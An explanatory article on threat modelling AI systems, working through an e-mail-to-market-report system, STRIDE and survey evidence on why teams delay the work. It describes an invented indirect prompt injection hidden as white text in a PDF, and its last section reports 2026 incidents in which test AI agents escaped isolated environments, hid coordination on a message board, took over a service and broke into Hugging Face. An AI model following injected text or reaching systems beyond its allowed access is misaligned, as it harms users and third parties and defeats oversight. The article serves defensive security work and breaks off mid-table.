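# Why threat modelling of AI systems is hard in practice, and what helps

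## What threat modelling an AI system involves

Threat modelling is the work of studying a system's design to find out how an attacker could harm it, and of deciding what to do about each possibility before anyone tries. Engineers call the result a threat model: a description of the system, the threats to it and the mitigations they have chosen. A mitigation is any change that removes a threat or makes it less likely or less harmful. Microsoft has had written methods for this work since 1999, according to Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008). Most modern methods come down to four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains one by one:

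1. What are we working on? The team describes the system, usually with a drawing.
2. What can go wrong? The team looks for ways in which an attacker could do harm.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team ranks the threats and chooses a response to each.
4. Did we do a good enough job? The team checks its analysis and tests the mitigations.

A team can ask these questions while the design is still a sketch on a whiteboard, or a year after customers started using the product. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners recommend early and frequent analysis. Shostack's reason for starting early is that a team that finds a risk late has fewer choices left and tends to end up arguing about priorities. A reactive culture leads to this problem because the organisation pays for security work only after an incident, by which time it has usually written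 the code and connected other software to it.

Attackers can steal an AI system's passwords or overload its servers, as they can with any other software. The model adds AI-specific threats, which work through its data, inputs, outputs or learned behaviour.

### A system that turns e-mails into market reports

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system of this kind at a small or medium-sized firm. Customers e-mail the firm, sometimes attaching PDF files. The system processes these automatically and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It also registers new customers and displays results on a dashboard.

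Large language models (LLMs) do part of this work. They process the e-mails and PDFs, check e-mails for duplicates, prepare the firm's internal customer records and write the reports. The firm uses Azure OpenAI, a service that Microsoft hosts, rather than models it built itself. Other Microsoft products handle the workflow and the customer data.

The system takes in documents from outsiders and holds sensitive information about customers. The firm's developers said this combination was why AI-specific threats mattered to them.

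Suppose one PDF comes from an attacker. (This example is invented; Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report no such attack on the firm.) The page shows an ordinary request for a report. Below it, the attacker has added a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the model to mark the document as valid and to include other customers' figures in the next report.

### What are we working on?

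Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram, a drawing of how information moves through a system. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe its symbols in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's approach. A rectangle represents an external entity, meaning a person or system outside the team's control. A circle represents a process, meaning any program or computation. Two parallel lines represent a data store, such as a file or a database, and an arrow represents a data flow between any of these. For security work they add a dotted line, the trust boundary, which separates the parts the team trusts from those it does not.

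The diagram of the e-mail system has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count 3 of the processes as LLM-assisted but analyse 4: PDF processing, validated e-mail processing, customer record preparation and report generation.

The attacker's PDF enters PDF processing along the arrow for e-mail attachments. Two arrows leave that process, one for a processing status and one for metadata about the attachment. The diagram shows where to look next, because the hidden sentence's effects on the model can reach the rest of the system only through those two outputs or through a connection missing from the diagram. Hernan and colleagues offer rules of thumb for catching missing connections. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, and data never passes from a person to a disk without a process in between.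 They also advise drawing everything beyond the trust boundary as a plain external entity, since an attacker need not use the firm's software or follow its protocols.

Describing a language model takes more detail than these symbols usually show. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to record how the system assembles the prompt (the full text sent to the model), which outside data enters it, which tools the model can use and where a person has to approve an action. For the PDF, the analyst needs to know whether the system puts the extracted text directly after the firm's instructions.

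The model also comes from an outside supplier. The firm can draw Azure OpenAI as a process, but it cannot examine the model's training data or internals. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues warn that if a supplier's model is compromised, the systems that depend on it inherit the weakness. None of the three methods they tried had symbols for such dependencies.

Time becomes a constraint as soon as the drawing starts, because someone has to trace all 27 flows and find out what each one carries. Shostack suggests reading the question as "what are we working on right now?", so that a team analyses only the part it is changing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues similarly limited their analysis to the AI-assisted processes and the flows in and out of them. However, a team with a narrow scope can miss threats that appear only when the parts work together.

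### What can go wrong?

The best-known aid for answering the second question is STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat developed at Microsoft. The meanings in the table follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*. The third column gives the security property that each threat violates, according to Hernan and colleagues. The examples apply the checklist to the e-mail system.

| Threat | Meaning | Property | Example |
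|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | An outsider writes to the firm under a customer's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | Text from the PDF alters a customer's record |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having sent the PDF |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | One customer's figures appear in another's report |
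| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | Oversized PDFs tie up the model and run up costs |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | A sender triggers an action reserved for staff |

Analysts do not need to check every part of the drawing for every threat. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, all six threats apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, while spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. The e-mail system still has 166 pairs of element and threat to consider.

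STRIDE describes the harm that the malicious PDF could do quite well, but it helps much less with the cause. The attacker wrote the file, it arrived intact, and the trouble starts when the model processes it. An analyst who reaches "tampering" on the attachment flow will probably think instead of somebody altering the file on its way to the firm, and will propose encryption, which would not prevent this attack.

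This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker puts text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Conventional software treats a customer's document as data, but a language model receives the document and the firm's instructions as a single stream of text and, according to Microsoft, can interpret any of it as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document or web page that the system processes. Microsoft (2025) names the theft of users' data as one of the most widely demonstrated results of indirect injection. White text on a white page can still work because, as OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* explains, the text has to be legible only to the model.

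In the example attack, PDF processing would extract all the text, including the white sentence, and the system would add it to the prompt. The model would then produce the output the attacker wanted, and the system would pass on a status of "valid". Getting other customers' figures into a report is harder, because the model that reads the PDF may have no access to them. The hidden sentence would have to be saved in a data store and reach the model that writes the reports. An analyst can check whether this is possible by following the arrows. The inputs to report generation are authorisation data and prepared customer records, so the analyst has to check whether any text from a PDF ever ends up in a customer record.

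Three more AI-specific threats belong on the analyst's list:

- Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model trains on or draws on, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A PDF with no hidden instructions but with plausible false sales figures could poison the records behind later reports, and the model would be working exactly as designed.
- Membership inference is an attempt to find out, by querying a model, whether a particular record was in its training data. It would matter to this firm if someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on customers' records.
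- Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by sending it many queries and learning from the answers. Here the loss would fall mainly on the supplier, as the firm has no model of its own to steal.

Analysts who do not know these attacks can look them up in a threat catalogue, a list of known threats. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks the ten security risks that its contributors consider most critical in software built on language models. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, is a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems. One of its numbered entries, *LLM Prompt Injection*, has a definition and a list of variants.

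A catalogue does not remove the need for expertise, and a lack of expertise does the most harm at this question. Shostack described Microsoft's version of STRIDE as "usable by non-experts", which is reasonable for ordinary software, because a developer who has never studied security still knows what it means for a stranger to read a database. The same developer may not know that a sentence in a PDF can redirect a program. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI-oriented methods to the e-mail system, and the one closest to STRIDE did not identify prompt injection. They then showed the results to seven of the firm's developers. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and said of data leaking through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". These are first impressions from people who read a summary and did not do the analysis, but they come from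 the team that built the system.

Security specialists, by contrast, will recognise an injection attack once they see it, but may not know what the model retains, what goes into its prompt or how reliably it follows the firm's instructions. Assessing the threat from the PDF requires knowledge of both security and the model.

### What are we going to do about it?

A team can't address every threat at once, so it has to rank them. Traditionally, teams do this by multiplying the harm a threat would do by its likelihood. Estimating likelihood requires threat intelligence (evidence about who attacks which systems, how, and how often), which is scarce for AI systems.

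For the 2026 edition of its list of LLM risks, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the experts put prompt injection first for the third year running, while a ranking by incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if few attackers tried, and an incident database can't show which explanation is right. Microsoft places indirect prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to it. Such reports are good evidence that the attack works, but little evidence of how often criminals use it against a firm that writes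 market reports.

Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to decide the form of the response, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide product. A small firm does not have that volume. A better reason for it to rank by impact is that an attacker deliberately sets up rare conditions that would almost never arise by chance, as Hernan and colleagues argued twenty years ago. For the PDF, the leak of another customer's figures goes near the top of the list and the false status goes below it, unless a later step relies on that status to let a document through.

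Shostack distinguishes four responses to a risk: to mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The firm could eliminate this route by refusing PDFs, at the cost of part of the service. It could accept the risk of a false status, if a person would notice the error later. A contract with the supplier might shift some of the financial loss, though hardly the loss of a customer's trust. For the rest it needs mitigations, and Microsoft lists several that fit the case:

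- keep the firm's instructions separate from the text of the PDF, and mark that text as untrusted;
- give the model that processes PDFs no access to customer records;
- check the model's output before it goes further, for instance by accepting only a fixed set of status values;
- have a person approve a report before it leaves the firm.

The first of these makes a successful injection less likely but cannot rule one out, because the model still takes in the attacker's words and can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The other three limit the damage after a successful injection. In its 2026 list, OWASP advises assuming that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In conventional security work, by contrast, a team usually finds a flaw, fixes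 it and closes the ticket.

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists drawbacks of these restrictions, including extra development effort, slower responses and the continuing work of reviewing logs and approving actions. The e-mail system is meant to save the firm's staff from handling requests by hand, so having a person read every report reduces the work it saves.

### Did we do a good enough job?

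Shostack words the last question as "did we do a good job?". The Threat Modeling Manifesto adds "enough" for the sake of beginners. Shostack sees merit in the change but worries that it draws attention away from improvement over the years. A team can mechanically check that it has a diagram, that the hidden sentence in the PDF is on its list of threats, and that each mitigation has a ticket and an owner. It is much harder to tell whether the list is complete. Hernan and colleagues admitted in 2006 that there was no well-established measure of a threat model's quality.

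Testing a mitigation is harder too. With conventional software, a tester can send the malicious file once, see the program reject it and expect the same result tomorrow. A language model might ignore the hidden sentence nine times and follow it on the tenth. In Help Net Security's *AI isn’t one system, and your threat model shouldn’t be either*, Naor Penso, head of security at the chip company Cerebras Systems, says predictable behaviour is the first assumption to fail with language models. He adds that the variation makes it harder to tell a model's normal behaviour from the signs of an attack. The firm would have to send the PDF many times, with the hidden sentence worded in several ways, and decide what failure rate it will accept. A control outside the model is easier to check. If the process that handles PDFs has no permission to open customer records, testing that permission once is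 enough until someone changes it.

The answer can also become outdated without any change to the firm's code. The supplier may replace the hosted model with a newer version that treats hidden text differently, or new documents may enter the records the system uses to write its reports. In ordinary development, teams usually revisit the threat model when the code changes. For this system the team needs other signals, such as a notice from the supplier or a scheduled repeat of the tests, and each repeat takes hours of the same few developers' time.

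## Finding out which obstacle holds a team back

A team that keeps postponing its threat model, or finishes one with no AI-specific threats in it, may lack expertise, time or threat intelligence, or may work in a reactive culture. These obstacles are easy to confuse because any of them can leave the team with the same unfinished document, but each needs a different remedy. For example, a course on AI security does little for developers who have no time to apply it, and a shorter threat modelling session won't help people who have never heard of prompt injection.

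### Interviews at seven Dutch organisations

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) draws on ten interviews with 13 people at 7 organisations, held between August 2022 and February 2023. Three of the interviews had two participants, and most lasted about an hour. The organisations each have thousands of employees and work in energy, finance, shipping, transport and the public sector. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the research and supplied the contacts. Some details below come from a longer report that the same researchers wrote for the centre, *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023).

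All 13 participants have security jobs. When they say that developers lack time or don't think like attackers, they are describing colleagues whom the researchers did not interview.

Verreydt and colleagues sort the challenges into nine groups. They do not use the four obstacles above, so the table's last column is an interpretation.

| Group of challenges | What participants described | Closest obstacle |
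|---|---|---|
| Planning | The right moment is hard to find, and the security team can't support every development team | Time |
| Training materials | Worked examples take long to write, and teams then repeat them instead of finding new threats | Expertise |
| Modelling | Architecture documents are missing or out of date | None |
| Finding and ranking threats | The list of threats grows quickly, and teams guess at the risks | Time, expertise and threat intelligence |
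| Follow-up | Teams often do not act on the results | None |
| Tool support | Users have to enter a lot of detail and need expertise to interpret the output | Time and expertise |
| Involving management | Managers do not see the value of the work, so resources are hard to get | Reactive culture |
| Demonstrating effectiveness | Nobody can measure how much security the work adds | None |
| Differences within the organisation | Office IT staff and industrial control staff have different policies and habits | None |

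On expertise, participants told Sion and colleagues that developers think about how software behaves when everything goes well, and that some find talk of attacks far-fetched while others are afraid of doing the exercise wrong. One participant thought that teams could do the work themselves after seeing it once, except for "that last 5%", which only security experts notice. That estimate is for ordinary software, and the missing share is probably larger for a system built on language models, where the developers may not know the main attack. Good facilitators are also hard to train, because they need to know security and be able to adapt a session to each team.

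Lack of time affects both developers and security teams. Developers lose interest in long sessions, so participants preferred several meetings of about two hours to one of half a day or more. Even then, scheduling a few crucial people could take longer than anything else. Security teams had more development teams than they could support. Some were still working through a backlog of high-risk systems already in use, which left little time for new designs.

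In the STRIDE scheme that Hernan and colleagues describe, each extra data flow adds three pairs of element and threat, so the work grows in proportion to the number of flows. One participant overstated this by complaining that the time STRIDE takes grows "exponentially" with the number of flows. The complaint is still fair, because a team that tried to cover all 166 pairs for the e-mail system in one two-hour session would have about 43 seconds for each.

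The interviews contain less about reactive culture. Participants said that getting resources from senior managers always took effort, and that managers rarely attended sessions, partly because they feared the discussion would be too technical. But participants did not generally say that incidents had led their organisations to take up threat modelling, and most named no trigger beyond having heard of the technique and its benefits. However, Verreydt and colleagues spoke only to organisations that already do some threat modelling, so their sample would be unlikely to include an organisation that waits for an attack.

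Participants mentioned threat intelligence mainly to say that it did not reach the threat modelling session. They said that teams seldom discuss who might attack them, and one said that developers asked to estimate a risk "would still be guessing it". Two participants wanted incident responders to join because they know which weaknesses attackers use, but those colleagues rarely had time. These organisations therefore had some of the evidence, but another department held it. A team working on an AI system may have incident responders with no such evidence to share, and public incident records are also limited.

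### Problems outside the four obstacles

Four of the nine groups fit none of the obstacles. The most practical of these is poor documentation. One participant said the documents they received were "almost never up-to-date", and another said that no single record described the whole system, even in outline. Teams therefore began sessions by correcting the drawing of the system. Inviting more architects did not necessarily help, because one participant found that the discussion then lost focus. Unless someone updates the documents, the team will have to make the same corrections at its next session, although from the outside the problem looks like a lack of time.

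Missing follow-up affects teams that have already done the analysis. Several participants described results that nobody acted on, sometimes because the product owner (the person who decides what a development team works on next) had other priorities. This happened especially where a policy made threat modelling compulsory and teams treated it as a formality. In other cases the team was willing, but an outside hosting company had to make the fix, which meant tickets, phone calls and long e-mail exchanges. One participant warned that teams may each assume another team will deal with the problem. The firm with the e-mail system could easily end up in this position, because Microsoft hosts its models.

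Some of the other problems may arise because it is hard to show that threat modelling works. One participant called its value "an article of faith". Verreydt and colleagues regard this difficulty as a root cause because managers and product owners who can't see the benefit give the work little time and don't follow up on its results. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, some of what looks like a reactive culture is ordinary doubt about an unproven technique. However, it is based on the opinions of people who promote threat modelling, and interviews can't establish which problem causes which.

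The evidence for the last of the four groups, differences within the organisation, comes mainly from one participant who works with industrial control systems. Security staff and data scientists could conceivably clash in a similar way, but nobody in the study reported this.

Most of the participants were advocates of threat modelling, and none came from an organisation that had tried it and given up. The researchers avoided counting answers because 13 people are too few, so their work doesn't show which challenge is the most common. They heard no major new problems in the later interviews, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for large organisations of this kind, though not necessarily for small firms. The interviews were not about AI systems, and they ended about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

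### The problems that organisations report most often

A larger survey does rank the challenges. Threat Modeling Connect, a community of practitioners, ran it in spring 2025 with more than 50 questions. According to Threat Modeling Connect's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, over 60 organisations took part and faced about ten challenges each on average. The three most common appear in Threat Modeling Connect's *How do you tackle these top 3 challenges in threat modeling?*:

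1. The list of system components, data flows or assets is incomplete.
2. The team that owns the system does not set aside people or time to provide information about it.
3. Participants do not know the approach, for example STRIDE.

The most common challenge is the documentation problem from the Dutch interviews, which belongs to none of the four obstacles. It affects the analysis directly, because a team working from a diagram has no reason to think about attacks on a component missing from that diagram. In Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, 37% of the organisations named diagrams as a main source for identifying threats. The second challenge could come from a lack of time or from low priority, and the wording doesn't show which. The third is a mild lack of expertise. A facilitator can explain STRIDE in under an hour, but cannot teach a team how language models fail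 in that time.

The survey also supports what the Dutch participants said about managers. In 52% of the organisations, nobody reports regularly to management on threat modelling.

An average of ten challenges suggests that a team should expect to find several causes. The exact number is less informative because it depends on how the questionnaire asked about challenges and who finished it. The organisers recruited respondents from their own community. In the discussion under Threat Modeling Connect's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here*, a reader mentioned 73 complete responses and pointed out that people who follow such a community are a biased sample. The survey probably missed organisations that have never tried threat modelling entirely.

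Two members of the community wrote the report, which the community calls vendor-independent. But the community's own page says that it is powered by IriusRisk, which sells a threat modelling tool. There is no sign that this changed the results, but a company that sells such tools benefits when a survey finds that organisations struggle without them.

### How many organisations have security practices for AI

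Neither the interviews nor the published survey results show how often organisations do threat modelling for AI systems. Official UK figures cover the broader question of whether organisations have any security practices for AI. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) included questions on AI for the first time. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned interviews for it with a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025.

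Among the businesses, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of this group, 24% had practices or processes for managing the security risks of AI. Another 38% planned to introduce them within twelve months, and 31% had no plans to. For the charities, the last three figures were similar, at 27%, 37% and 28%.

The group behind the 24% figure includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet, so the share among actual users may be higher. But even if every business with such practices were among the 21% of all businesses that had already adopted AI tools, only about 35% of those users would have them.

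DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) reported more encouraging numbers. Of 239 businesses using AI in early 2024, 40% had security practices specifically for it, 47% had none and 13% did not know. These numbers do not show that such practices have since become rarer, because the 2024 interviewers called businesses in selected sectors, deliberately included many medium and large ones, and did not weight the answers to match the population. They also asked this question only of businesses that already used AI.

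The older survey is more useful for its follow-up questions. The interviewers asked 150 businesses that had AI security practices, or intended to have them, what these were. The most common answer was firewalls for AI, at 27%, and 29% did not know. The nearest thing to threat modelling on the list was a data protection risk assessment, which 5% mentioned. Businesses without such practices, and without plans for them, gave several reasons:

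- 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it.
- 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive.
- 11% did not use AI widely enough to justify special measures.
- 10% thought their general security practices already covered it.

DSIT does not list a lack of time among the main reasons. The businesses may still have lacked time, since an organisation that sees no need for the work never finds out whether it has the hours. The belief that general practices are enough has a parallel in how specialists work. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security.

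Most studies cover either threat modelling or AI security, and few cover both. SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026) reports a vendor-sponsored survey of 536 security practitioners, of whom 76% had a role in governing their organisation's use of AI and 73% said AI had changed their team's training requirements. Most of the questions concerned AI as a tool for security work, and the results do not show whether these people can analyse an AI system for threats. Studies of AI practitioners' security knowledge provide part of the missing evidence. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cover both threat modelling and AI security, but only at one firm, with seven developers.

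Applying the Dutch findings to AI teams therefore involves some guesswork. The findings on full calendars, old diagrams and forgotten tickets probably carry over, because those problems have little to do with the technology. The findings on expertise and threat intelligence are less certain to carry over, and those problems are likely to be worse for AI systems.

### Telling the obstacles apart

The table below combines findings from the interviews and surveys above with the demands of analysing an AI system. Its checks are suggestions, and nobody has tested whether teams that use the table identify the right obstacle.

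| What the team sees | Likely obstacle | Quick check | Confusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find two hours for a session | Time | List the optional work the team did last month | "No time" can mean low priority. If optional work got done, the hours existed |
| Sessions end before the team reaches the threats | Outdated documents | Note how many minutes go on correcting the drawing | This looks like a lack of time, but longer sessions will not fix the documents |
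| The list has stolen passwords and overloaded servers, but nothing that works through the model | Expertise | Describe one AI-specific attack and ask the team to trace it through the diagram | If the team traces it easily, the checklist may be at fault, because it never prompted them |
| Nobody can explain what goes into the model's prompt | Expertise | Ask the developer who built that part | The supplier may not disclose the information, and training will not reveal it |
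| Threat models appear only after launch or after an incident | Reactive culture | Compare the dates of the last few threat models, launches and incidents | A security team with a backlog is also late, even if managers support early work |
| Managers refuse to pay for the work | Reactive culture | See whether they pay for other prevention, such as backups and staff training | Managers who do may simply doubt that threat modelling works |
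| People argue about how likely an attack is | Threat intelligence | Ask each person what evidence their estimate rests on | If they disagree about how the attack works, they lack expertise, and incident data will not settle it |
| Security testers keep finding threats that were already on the list | Missing follow-up | Pick five agreed mitigations and look for a ticket, an owner and a result | The analysis was good enough to find these threats, so repeating it will not help |

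"No time" is the hardest complaint to interpret, partly because people sincerely believe it. Participants in the Dutch study insisted that developers did care about security but had too much else to think about. Calendars and completed tickets are better evidence than stated priorities. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), a survey by a software vendor, found that over three quarters of security practitioners saw threat modelling as a top priority, yet under half did it formally on every release.

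Suppose the developers of the e-mail system say they can't spare two hours for a threat model, but their tickets show that in the same month they spent two days on new dashboard colours that no customer had requested. The person to talk to is whoever chose that work over the threat model, and they may not know what a hidden sentence in a PDF could do. If the tickets show instead that the team postponed its own repairs and dropped features to meet a customer's deadline, the team really is short of time and needs a smaller analysis or more people.

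When several rows fit, the order of the remedies matters. A team with an outdated drawing and little knowledge of AI should correct the drawing first, at least for the parts around the model, because an outside expert would otherwise spend the first paid hours finding out how the system works. If earlier mitigations still have no owner, assigning them takes a few minutes and will probably reduce risk sooner than another session would.

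## Getting the work done before an incident forces it

Organisations usually have understandable reasons for doing threat modelling only after a launch or an incident. A product owner can show customers a new feature the week it ships, but a security engineer who persuades the product owner to choose a safer design has nothing to show, because nobody can tell a prevented attack from one that would never have been tried. Systems already in use also produce alerts that someone has to deal with today, as the Dutch security teams with their backlogs knew. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, complains that enterprises too often address vulnerabilities only after someone has exploited them.

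### What developers get rewarded for

The closest evidence on these incentives concerns privacy, not security. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who build consumer AI products at 20 technology companies and 5 start-ups. Each described the privacy work on one product, including what had prompted it and what had got in the way.

The most common motive was compliance with laws and company policies, which 19 of the 35 interviewees mentioned. Nine mentioned business reasons, such as worried clients or a wish to stand out from competitors, and five mentioned a personal wish to build responsible products. Their list of obstacles was longer. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the interviewers did not ask about threat modelling.

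| What held privacy work back | Participants | Likely equivalent in threat modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 19 | Hours for the diagram, the session and the mitigations |
| Features and user experience come first | 9 | The same |
| Careers depend on other things | 7 | Nobody gets promoted for an attack that did not happen |
| The model performs less well | 7 | A restricted model is less useful |
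| Meeting the rules counts as enough | 6 | A completed template counts as a threat model |
| Another team is responsible | 5 | Developers leave the subject to the security team |
| No influence over decisions | 3 | The person who sees the threat can't change the plan |

One engineer said that "we're always rewarded for delivering things on time, and as fast as we can". A technical lead said that colleagues who do privacy work properly complete fewer projects and get promoted more slowly. Lee and colleagues observe that the drawbacks of privacy work were easy to make tangible, while its benefits stayed abstract. The benefits of preventing an attack are hard to show for the same reason.

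The numbers count the people who raised a subject, so they are a poor guide to how common each problem is across the industry. All the participants had done some privacy work, and people who avoid it might have given worse reasons. Privacy law has also applied to most of these products for years, and a company can be fined for ignoring it. But many teams break no law when they skip a threat model for an AI system, so the strongest motive in these interviews is probably weaker for AI security.

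Sellers of security services see similar reluctance among their clients. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 AI security providers in the UK. Those who met little interest said that security was not a priority for the client, that clients underestimated a breach, or that clients thought their existing measures were enough. Few providers answered this question, and all of them want to sell more, but the last explanation matches what UK businesses themselves told DSIT in 2024.

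### Whether late fixes really cost more

People who want managers to pay for early analysis often tell them that a flaw costs 100 times more to fix after release than during design. The best-documented source is Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm combined figures from large projects of the 1970s, at companies such as IBM and TRW, and found differences of about that size for requirements errors. The factor was closer to five on small projects. Boehm and Basili repeated both estimates in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), but presentations rarely include the smaller one.

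Many slides credit the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" instead. The Register reported in 2021 that the software consultant Laurent Bossavit had traced that reference to a 1987 textbook, which cites notes from an internal IBM training course. Nobody seems to have found the data behind the notes.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined records from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. They found that problems resolved in a later phase did not consistently take much more effort than problems resolved soon after they arose. However, all the teams used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with early reviews, which may have removed the hardest-to-fix mistakes before they could spread. The study also measured developers' effort, which doesn't include the damage a security flaw can do.

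So it isn't safe to promise a manager a general factor of 100. The narrower claim that problems are harder to fix after launch does hold for design flaws, meaning weaknesses in how the parts of a system fit together. If the e-mail system's instructions to the model are badly worded, a developer can change them in an afternoon, before or after launch. But if the firm has given one model access to both incoming PDFs and all customer records, the timing matters. Separating the two at the design stage means redrawing a few arrows on a whiteboard, while doing it after launch means changing permissions, splitting a process, moving data and testing every report that relied on the old arrangement. This follows from how software depends on other software, and nobody has measured a reliable ratio for it in AI systems.

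ISACA argues that threat modelling has a clear return, because an organisation that foresees an attack can prepare for it. This is a reason to expect a return, but a manager who asks how large it is will need an estimate for the specific system.

### The case for waiting

A small team can't analyse everything, and most of the threats it imagines will never happen, so the time spent on them is wasted. A real attack, by contrast, shows exactly which weakness matters. A firm that invests in good logs, backups and people who can make repairs quickly is also better prepared for attacks that no catalogue lists. This argument is stronger for AI systems than for ordinary software, because there is less evidence about which attacks to expect and because a supplier may change the AI model less than a year after the threat model is written.

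Two papers from 2010 work the argument out mathematically. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, by Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, models a defender who predicts nothing and moves the budget towards whatever attackers have exploited so far. Over many rounds, this defender can do nearly as well as the best fixed plan anyone could have made in advance, as long as the defender does not overreact to the latest attack. In Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link*, a defender who is very unsure where the next attack will come may also do better to wait, depending on how much it costs to upgrade the defences later.

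Some invented numbers show where the argument fails. Suppose the threat model of the e-mail system and its mitigations take 60 hours. If a false "valid" status takes 5 hours to correct, the analysis has to prevent 12 of them to save as much time as it took, and the firm may as well wait and see. If a leak of customers' figures would cost the equivalent of 2,000 hours in lost business and legal work, the analysis is worth doing once it lowers the chance of a leak by more than 3 percentage points. Barth and colleagues' result doesn't help with the leak, because it concerns losses over many rounds, and a small firm may not survive its first leak.

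Waiting also works only if the firm notices the attack. A stolen password often leaves a strange login behind, but a poisoned sales figure in a market report looks like any other, and the firm might learn of it from an angry customer months later or not at all. The calculation is also misleading if the damage falls on outsiders rather than on the firm that decides to wait.

### What happened when test agents reached outside systems

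Two cases from 2026 show that detection and repair can fail even in companies with large security staffs. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during similar tests. These cases are informative about how organisations respond to warnings, but they say little about how often criminals attack AI systems, because the intruders were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models.

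OpenAI had several. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
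- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents with the intrusion, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The advisory firm IANS goes further in its headline, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The repair in early July was in fact quick, but it failed because the people in charge did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. They fixed the service and restarted the tests with the same kind of agent.

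OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This gives some support to the argument that reacting to incidents can work and that OpenAI simply did it badly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after studying this incident, and detecting a known attack is easier than detecting the next unknown one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine events between 7 and 13 July, so outsiders have not checked its account of the earlier warnings.

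Anthropic's case is different because the company had already done much preventive work. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. That effort left out its model evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Somebody had left internet access open in a partner's test environment, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none.

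A developer can't fix a problem quickly if it takes months to detect. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents when they happened. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some of the relevant ones. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

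The table sets out what the two companies reported in August about their earlier controls and what they changed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controls | Safeguards for released models did not cover all internal tests. Network rules reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time | It relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment |
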